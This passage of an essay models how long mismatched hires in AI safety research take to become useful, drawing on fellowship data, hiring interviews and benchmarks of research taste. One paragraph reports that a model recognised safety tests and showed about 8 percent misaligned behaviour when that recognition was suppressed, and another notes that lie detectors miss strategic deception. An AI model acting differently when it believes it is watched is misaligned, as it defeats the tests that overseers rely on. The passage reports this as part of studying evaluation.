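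If the institute hires ten people a month, it fills its posts by month 2 and has 18 useful people at month 6 instead of 9. This gain comes entirely from starting everyone earlier. Each person still takes just as long to become useful, and the institute still loses 96 researcher-months. Faster hiring could also lengthen ramp-up, because the same senior staff would have more newcomers to watch at once. If this raised the discovery delay from five months to seven, average ramp-up time would rise to 8 months.

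Managers find this kind of delay hard to allow for even when they know its length. In *An Experimental Investigation of Time Delays in Software Project Staffing*, Bosley (1994) had about 50 graduate students run the same simulated software project, based on data from a NASA project. Every 40 working days, they received a progress report and then chose how many staff to have. Their written instructions gave the time needed to hire staff (12 or 60 days, depending on the group) and to assimilate them (9 or 80 days). Students who faced both long delays strayed furthest from the best staffing level.

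*Coping with staffing delays in software project management* (Sengupta, 1999) reports that students with assimilation delays did worse on cost and completion time than those with hiring delays, and that those with both did considerably worse than either. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the long assimilation delay was 20 days longer than the long hiring delay. An institute with mismatched hires is in a harder position than these students, because nobody tells it how long the delay will be.

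### Senior colleagues' time

The calculation so far counts only the time of the unproductive hires themselves, but they also need help. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of research on onboarding, reports that senior developers say mentoring affects their own productivity.

Suppose each unproductive hire takes a tenth of a senior colleague's time. At month 5 the institute has 6 useful hires and 24 unproductive ones, who together take up the time of 2.4 senior colleagues. The net gain from all 30 hires is 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 people. Without mismatch, it would be 10 − 2 = 8. At month 3, when none of the first 20 hires is useful, the institute gets less done than it did before it started hiring.

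Software engineers know a version of this as Brooks's law: adding people to a late project makes it later. *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development* is a McGill University assignment in which students reproduce the law in a simulation. The result depends heavily on how much help newcomers need. If each of the institute's unproductive hires took a quarter of a senior's time instead of a tenth, the net gain at month 5 would be zero.

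An employer might respond by cutting back on supervision, but that could lengthen the discovery delay. Suppose seniors instead spend one extra day a month with each unproductive hire, asking what question the work is meant to answer, and that this halves the discovery delay. A day is about 5 percent of a working month, and the 30 hires are now unproductive for 6.2 months each on average, so the meetings take 30 × 6.2 × 0.05 = 9.3 months of senior time and save 30 months of newcomers' time. They are worthwhile unless a month of a senior's time is more valuable than three months of a newcomer's, which it might be in a subfield with very few seniors.

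### When the main task changes

In a young subfield, the work may change before a mismatched hire is ready for it. If the institute's main task changes at month 12, its mismatched hires contribute nothing to the original task, because even the earliest of them only become useful then. The well-matched hires do 99 months of useful work on it, compared with the 165 months the whole group would have done without mismatch.

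In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes how it moved, in only about a year, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on narrower safety problems. One reason it gives is that AI models were becoming more capable.

When the task changes, a mismatched hire may still be able to use some of what they have learned. For example, someone who has learned to ask what an agent gains by cheating can ask the same question about the next kind of agent. But a new task can also create mismatches, including for people whose expertise suited the old one.

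### When careful screening pays

Suppose the institute could screen applicants more carefully, perhaps with a trial project, but this would add two months to each search. Every post would then stay empty for two more months, whoever eventually filled it. In return, the institute would save eight months for each mismatched hire it avoided. If screening lowers the mismatched share by Δ*m*, it saves time only when

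Δ*m* × 8 > 2

The share therefore has to fall by at least 0.25, from 0.4 to 0.15, for the institute to break even. This is demanding, because the screening would have to exclude more than three in five of the mismatched people the institute now hires. Counting senior colleagues' time makes it slightly easier to break even, because an empty post needs no supervision. If each unproductive hire takes up a tenth of a senior colleague's time, the required fall is about 0.23.

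To be worthwhile, screening has to lower the share by at least the added search time divided by *X*, so it is more worthwhile where mismatches take longer to discover. With a discovery delay of ten months, a fall of about 0.15 is enough. With a delay of one month, the share would have to fall by 0.5, which is impossible when it starts at 0.4, so the institute should hire sooner and correct people on the job.

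Screening can also select for the wrong thing. Employers often look for related experience because they expect it to make people productive immediately. *Unpacking Prior Experience* (Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard, 2008) tested this expectation with data on 771 applicants to an American insurer's call centers, 197 of whom were hired. People with more experience in the same occupation tended to be more skilled, and more skilled people tended to perform better. But among people with equal skill, those with more experience tended to perform worse. In the paper's units, the gain through skill was about 0.05 and the direct loss was 0.06, so the two roughly canceled out.

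The paper attributes the loss to habits that suited earlier employers. For example, a claims adjuster might learn to haggle with customers at one insurer and then join another that charges high prices for good service. Such habits do the most damage when two jobs look alike but differ in less obvious ways. Experience in unrelated occupations did not have this effect. If the same is true in AI safety, mismatch may be most common among people from fields that look closest to the new work, such as security specialists who study misbehaving agents. The comparison is loose, however, because the workers in the paper changed employers but stayed in the same occupation.

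Dokko and colleagues also found a smaller loss among workers whose supervisors rated them as adaptable, and they estimated no loss at the top rating of 5. An employer might therefore learn more from how applicants respond when a trial project contradicts their first idea than from their years of experience. But an interviewer may not judge adaptability as well as these supervisors, who had already seen the workers on the job.

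### Why discovery delay differs between fields

Discovery delay matters most in practice because it has no guaranteed end. Ordinary learning and relearning finish when a person has learned enough, but someone can do mismatched work until they retire. With the other numbers unchanged, the average ramp-up time is 5.4 months if the discovery delay is two weeks and 10 months if it is a year.

The delay depends on how often something happens that could reveal the mismatch, and how likely it is to do so. If checks come every *i* months and each has an independent chance *p* of revealing the problem, then on average

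*D* = *i* / *p*

A monthly check with a 20 percent chance gives the five months used above.

Failed experiments can keep the delay short by exposing mistaken assumptions. Suppose an interpretability researcher runs ten experiments a week, and each has a one in twenty chance of exposing a particular mistake. On average, they will discover it in two weeks. This requires experiments that can fail. For example, a researcher who predicts that changing a model's activations will make its writing happier can find out within the hour whether it did.

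A rising benchmark score gives no such warning. If each monthly review of scores has only a one in fifty chance of revealing that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, discovery takes more than four years on average. Weekly reviews wouldn't help much, because four looks at the same misleading score are not four independent checks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes such a delay. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. The team hoped these features would make any activation understandable, and it measured progress by how accurately a few features could reproduce the original activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, and the team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether its hope was justified.

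The team learned more when it tested predictions that could fail. It had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to outperform others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, although it still considers them useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. These researchers already worked in the subfield, so mismatch did not cause their mistake. If they could be misled by a rising number for months, so could a newcomer from a field where people trust such numbers for longer.

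Even a perfect score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing the tests. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. Someone who looked only at the score would have had no reason to run that experiment.

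If an argument can't be tested, there may never be a result that contradicts it. If a philosopher argues that chatbots cannot lie because they have no intentions, but doesn't say what observation would count against this, only a critic can reveal a mistake, and the two may then disagree for years. By contrast, when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated sentences, the results clearly showed that the probes failed.

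Mistakes in closed security cases can also take a long time to discover. The project simulations in MIT's *ESD.36 System Project Management*, a course on managing large projects, include a "delay in discovering rework", which is the average time before quality checks or later work reveal that a finished task needs redoing. Engineers often discover a badly made part when they try to attach the next one. Other researchers may not build anything on a closed case, so a mistake can stay hidden until the agent misbehaves in a new way.

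People don't necessarily overcome a mismatch with time. In the insurer's data, more time at the company did not significantly reduce the direct loss from earlier experience, although a study of 197 people could miss a modest improvement. Neel Nanda warns that novice researchers often become confident in a direction before they learn to doubt bad ones. He recommends that beginners limit early projects to one to five days and spend at least an hour after each one reviewing what went wrong.

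Google DeepMind suggests limiting open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests whether the insight is real. If each test had a 20 percent chance of revealing a mismatch, discovering it would take two and a half months on average, half the institute's figure. But the test task can become a misleading benchmark. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie. It would score very well but miss strategic deception.

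An employer can also shorten the delay for many people by sharing one discovery. Suppose the institute's mismatched hires all make the same mistake, and it is discovered in the first group at month 9. If the institute immediately tells everyone else, all 12 mismatched hires can start relearning at once and become useful at month 12, five months sooner than the last of them otherwise would. The loss falls from 96 researcher-months to 66, the same saving as halving everyone's discovery delay. This works only if people are willing to tell their colleagues that they spent months on the wrong problem.

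### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts people as useless until the day they become fully useful, but Ruth's closed cases, for example, did make the agents' environment safer. In a standard simulation of software projects by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, described in *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, new staff are half as productive as experienced staff. If mismatched hires were half as useful as their colleagues during correction time, the institute would lose 48 researcher-months, not 96.

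The calculation also assumes that nobody leaves. A mismatched hire who resigns on learning of the mismatch has used up nine months, and the replacement starts from the beginning. Abdel-Hamid (1989) found in a simulation that the rates at which staff leave, join and settle in can raise a software project's cost and duration by 40 percent or more (*A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*).

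Misleading results could do more damage than either of these. The formula assigns mismatched work a value of zero, but a wrong result can do harm if others believe it. If each of the 12 mismatched hires produced one result that sent three colleagues in the wrong direction for two months, the institute would lose another 72 researcher-months. If a company released a dangerous model because of a misleading benchmark score, researcher-months would not be a sensible measure of the harm.

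On the other hand, the formula omits the benefits of a fresh view. A security specialist who persuades a team to restrict its agents' permissions may prevent an incident that would have stopped everyone's work. If each mismatched hire saved colleagues eight months this way, the benefit would cancel the loss. An employer that hired only people who already think as the subfield does would reduce the mismatched share to zero but lose these benefits.

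The formula also assumes that someone at the institute knows what the right questions are. In a new subfield, the senior staff may be wrong about this, as Google DeepMind's team was about how to measure its progress. They might then record a newcomer who disagrees as mismatched, and spend three months training that person to make the same mistake.

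## What hiring and training records show about ramp-up time

To use the ramp-up formula, an employer needs figures for ordinary learning time, the share of mismatched hires, the time before anyone notices a mismatch, and the amount of senior staff time each newcomer takes. AI safety organizations rarely publish any of these. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of people who hire, fellowships that track their graduates, and a few newcomers who wrote about their first year.

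### Learning time

Some employers think newcomers need little training in AI safety itself. In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organizations in the field. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several thought one introductory course or fellowship could be enough for someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. They made an exception for technical research, which includes most work on misbehaving agents, robustness and model internals.

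BlueDot, a training organization that runs a 30-hour course, interviewed more than ten hiring managers and concluded that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, meaning familiarity with the risks and the field. It then recommends its own course, so it isn't a neutral judge. The managers most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start, which nobody learns to do in 30 hours.

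Participants in eight interviews published in 2026 (seven conversations and one written answer) gave similar estimates. Several thought a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most jobs outside research in weeks. A reader who had run a regional AI safety group doubted this, at least without far more individual mentoring than newcomers get. All these estimates are of the time needed to learn enough to be hired or to follow the work. None of the employers checked them against how long people took to produce something useful after starting.

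Fellowships come closer to such a check. MATS planned a ten-week program for autumn 2026, and Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports how many fellows have published a paper since taking part. For each of cohorts 5 to 8, the table combines the two groups that MATS lists separately.

| Cohort | Fellows | Fellows with a paper | Share |
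|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| 6 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

Fellows in cohort 9 had had about six months to publish, and those in cohort 6 about two years. If the cohorts are evenly spaced, cohort 8 had had about a year. A typical fellow therefore seems to take between six months and a year to publish a first paper, but about a quarter of the fellows in cohorts 6 and 7 still had none.

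This figure is a rough guide to ramp-up time. It may be too long, because writing and submitting a paper takes time after the useful work is done. It may also be too short, because some papers answer the wrong question and because MATS is selective, making about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026.

Fellowships also make ramp-up look shorter for whoever hires their graduates. Over 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on safety. They had already spent four months learning from Anthropic researchers, and a record that begins on the first day of the job leaves those months out. Some people need more than one program. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined 647 online profiles of participants in nine fellowships and found that 11 percent had gone on to another fellowship.

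Some of the time a fellowship saves is in the job search. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the program with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that respondents lean toward engaged and successful alumni.

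### Posts that stay empty

Employers can avoid long ramp-up times by rejecting candidates who might be slow to become productive. The best evidence that some do this comes from 25 interviews conducted in 2026 for a follow-up to the small study above. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and seven were with leaders of organizations and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields from technology to law and healthcare. Most had volunteered after reading the earlier article, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. The results also aren't specific to research jobs.

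The interviewees described jobs that attract hundreds of applicants but stay unfilled for months. One organization received 670 applications for a single job. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totaling eight hours, for a job managing a small team. Some interviewees said employers openly preferred to leave a job unfilled rather than risk hiring the wrong person.

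Employers have some reason for this caution. Those whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 had few supervisors to spare and felt they could not risk a mistake. They relied most on references from trusted researchers who had worked with the candidate. Ordinary academic references count for little because, in the words of one summary, "every professor says their students are brilliant." Applicants from outside the field are the least likely to have worked with someone the employer trusts.

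Ramp-up times are hard to compare across institutes because cautious hiring moves the delay caused by mismatch from training records to hiring records. Suppose one institute fills a post in two months with a security tester who needs twelve more to become useful. Another institute turns the same tester down, searches for ten months, and hires someone who needs four. Both posts produce their first useful work after fourteen months, but the recorded ramp-up time is twelve months at the first institute and four at the second, so the second appears to have no problem with mismatch. A fair comparison would count from the day each institute had the money for the post.

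Nobody knows how much fear of mismatch lengthens vacancies in AI safety. MATS Research found that some larger organizations had room for more people but were held back by internal headcount limits. In the 2026 interviews, recruiters also complained of AI-written applications and of candidates who could not discuss the experience on their résumés. Sorting through these takes time even if the employer is willing to take risks.

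Fellowships show a similar pattern, although taking on a fellow is a much smaller commitment than hiring an employee. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and that many of these still leave places unfilled. Employers in other fields sometimes accept more risk. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial services wrote that firms there mostly accept that some hires will be bad and worry more about leaving a post open.

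### Able outsiders whom employers reject

Caution helps only if employers can recognize a mismatch before they hire, and several signs suggest they do this badly. In the 2026 interviews, one organization found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly poorly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Three organizations had trouble judging credentials from outside AI safety, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. One employer used a work test designed around different skills from those central to the job description.

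Employers can also hold false beliefs about the fields that applicants come from. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health reported that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly have to act on new problems without enough information or resources. If that is right, these employers rejected people for lacking a habit that they actually had and that a new subfield needs. This is one person's account, but better evidence of such errors is rare because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have performed.

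According to data MATS has published on how it chooses fellows, in summer 2026 it discounted applicants' research experience by its distance from the work they wanted to do. Direct experience counted in full, experience in an adjacent area counted for 85 percent, and experience in a distant one for 60 percent. A researcher from a distant field therefore needed a score two-thirds higher, before the discount, to tie with someone with direct experience.

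MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested other discounts on 480 final-stage applicants, 65 of whom were wanted by at least one group of mentors. Changing the discounts hardly improved predictions of whom the mentors would choose. This shows that mentors weight nearby experience about as heavily as the scoring formula does, which is not enough to justify MATS's description of its discounts as "essentially optimal." Both the mentors and the formula may be wrong, and only the fellows' later work could show whether the preference for nearby experience is justified.

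MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each ranking against a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides about 2,200 applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors wanted 15.1 percent of applicants in the fifth that best matched the reference and 3.8 percent in the fifth that matched it worst. A question like this might catch a mismatch with little effort, since someone with an odd view of the risks may study the wrong problem. But it would also penalize a newcomer who rightly disagrees with the reference order.

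Even a good application only weakly predicts how someone will perform. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each, everything in the application combined accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. According to MATS's overview of the whole analysis (2026), a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings in any of three cohorts.

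Some of this weakness comes from studying only people who were good enough to get in. Height is a poor predictor of who will score most among professional basketball players, because hardly any short players reach that level, but it still matters for getting there. A coding test could likewise screen out people who can't program without helping to rank the rest. MATS similarly thinks that applications in general can be used to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions among the strongest applicants are largely guesswork.

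Evidence about wrongly rejected applicants is rare, but MATS has a little. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* follows 14 applicants who failed the central screening but stayed in contention. Mentors later wanted eight of them (57 percent), a far higher rate than among ordinary applicants at the final stage. Most of the eight came through a separate process run by Neel Nanda, so the result may reflect one mentor's judgment, and it concerns selection, not the quality of their research. Still, if the screen rejects people an experienced mentor wants, it probably also rejects others like them whom no such mentor has seen.

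### Mismatched hires and the time before anyone notices

No survey or fellowship reports what share of newcomers are mismatched. The closest common statistic is how many stay in the field. Clay estimates that about 80 percent of fellowship alumni do, but he calls the figure a rough indication because he worked quickly, extracted data with AI tools and judged by eye who worked in AI safety. The profiles he used also cover only people who mentioned their fellowship online.

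Retention would be a poor measure of mismatch even if the figure were exact. A mismatched security specialist who closes case after case may be content to stay for years, while a well-matched researcher may leave for higher pay. In the 2026 interviews, one person with about 15 years of experience in digital products described arriving at organizations that then found no use for those skills, though an employer's records would show the post as filled.

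A breakdown of ramp-up time by earlier discipline would show whether people from security or philosophy take longer than others. Clay lists the effect of academic background as an open question. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* divides applicants by education level but not by subject. Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, without saying how many came from each or how they did.

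There is slightly more evidence on how long a mismatch takes to discover. Organizations told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision. A lack of independence can hide a mismatch, though the two are different. At Anthropic, mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. A newcomer who would have picked the wrong question may never have to pick one during the fellowship, and can still finish with a good paper. The mismatch would then show only in a later job where they have to choose the question themselves.

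Some organizations nevertheless asked for four-week work trials, which would let them try four to five times as many people. Four weeks should be enough to see whether someone can code or write clearly, but it is probably too short to reveal a mismatch. Ruth, for instance, would have spent her whole trial learning statistics, and her colleagues would have seen that she learned quickly.

### What newcomers say about their first year

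Personal accounts are the most likely source of dates, but they are few and self-selected. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus describes leaving a cybersecurity job in the fall of 2022 with a grant and preparing to spend a year learning to do alignment research. That planned year is three times the four months that the illustrative institute allows for ordinary learning, though it is not a measure of how long the learning took.

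*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a different kind of mismatch. Its writer switched from evaluating models to interpretability two weeks before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, retrained, struggled with the research and decided that it was a poor fit. By then the writer had a grant to do interpretability, which made it harder to leave, and stayed. Progress came when the writer used their engineering skills to speed up a collaborator's research. Those skills had been useful all along, but the writer needed someone else to provide the research question.

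Ramp-up time also depends on weekly working hours. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, the writer regrets spending too long on theory and then 453 hours on one project over 10 to 12 months of 2023. The project led to a workshop paper, but the writer now thinks the team should have published what it had at the end of the training camp where it began. Those hours average nine or ten a week and add up to less than three months of full-time work, so counting only calendar months would make part-time learners look three or four times slower than they are.

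At the other extreme, *Reflections on AISI* describes being asked for help within days of arriving at the UK's AI Security Institute. The task was to make sure the technical details were right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. The task was already defined and suited what the newcomer knew, so there was nothing to relearn. Of the four accounts, this one comes closest to showing how soon a new hire first contributed something useful.

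There is less evidence about ramp-up time for philosophers and academic machine-learning researchers. Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, for example, shows that two philosophers learned to train probes and use them well, but not how many months that took or how many false starts came first.

### The load on supervisors

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. An institute that wanted the same ratio for 30 new hires would need 25 mentors. The comparison is loose, because mentors usually have other jobs and may share fellows, and MATS's figures don't show how many hours mentors spend on each fellow. Still, the ratio suggests why fellowship results may not carry over to an employer with five senior researchers.

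Research managers can reduce the load on mentors by helping newcomers plan and finish their projects. When MATS asked mentors about the effect of this help after its winter 2023–24 program, the median mentor reported getting 10 percent more done. That figure is the mentors' own estimate of the time they saved, and it doesn't show how much time they still spent supervising. Research managers are also hard to find, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, although they don't need to be excellent researchers themselves.

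If cautious employers hire only people who need little supervision, their records will show that newcomers take up little of anyone's time. Those records are almost no help in estimating how much supervision the people they turned away would have needed.

### AI assistants and the choice of question

AI assistants should shorten ordinary learning. Some teams at AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. But senior engineers got much more from the tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. The interviews date from the end of 2025, and newer models may need less correction. No interviewee reported comparing how quickly newcomers became useful with and without AI.

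If AI assistants shorten only ordinary learning, mismatch will account for a larger share of the remaining delay. In the illustrative institute, mismatch adds 3.2 months to four months of ordinary learning, which is 44 percent of the total. If AI halved the learning time and changed nothing else, the share would rise to 62 percent. Employers seem to expect this kind of shift. They told MATS Research that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, the ability to tell which projects are worth doing.

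AI may be able to supply that taste, depending on which part of it a newcomer lacks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight machine-learning research tasks. The model designs each experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

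Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time experts and models need to reach the same score, so a model that takes 10 hours where an expert takes 20 is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 4.4, and cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt. A newcomer who doesn't know which experiment to run next can therefore get very good advice from a model, at least on tasks where results come quickly and are easy to check.

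But every task in *TasteVal* has a fixed research problem and scoring program, so nobody taking the test can work on the wrong problem or use the wrong measure. Jaffe and Sherburn state that they test the design and interpretation of experiments, not the choice of problem. With such a model, Tomas, the robustness researcher, might lower his jailbreak score in half the time, but he would still be using the wrong measure.

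*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of research question. It asks models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On the 92 pairs with the clearest preferences, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 percentage points.

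The model did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly in 69 percent of them. If those 74 are part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models in such cases pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question as posed, which would make them less helpful as advisers to someone who has posed the wrong question.

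Models seem to have had similar trouble outside AI safety. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether eleven leading models could distinguish four levels of quality among research pitches from management studies, and they barely beat chance. Models trained further on journals' publication decisions did better, so some of this judgment can be learned from records. But a new subfield has few past decisions to learn from, and a model trained on another discipline's journals might also import that discipline's standards.

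Experienced people find these choices hard too. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed only 53 percent of the time before their discussions. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had excluded the less confident answers. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. One supervisor's opinion that a newcomer has chosen the wrong question is therefore uncertain evidence of mismatch, so a second opinion is useful. None of these experiments tested whether newcomers chose better questions after getting a model's advice.
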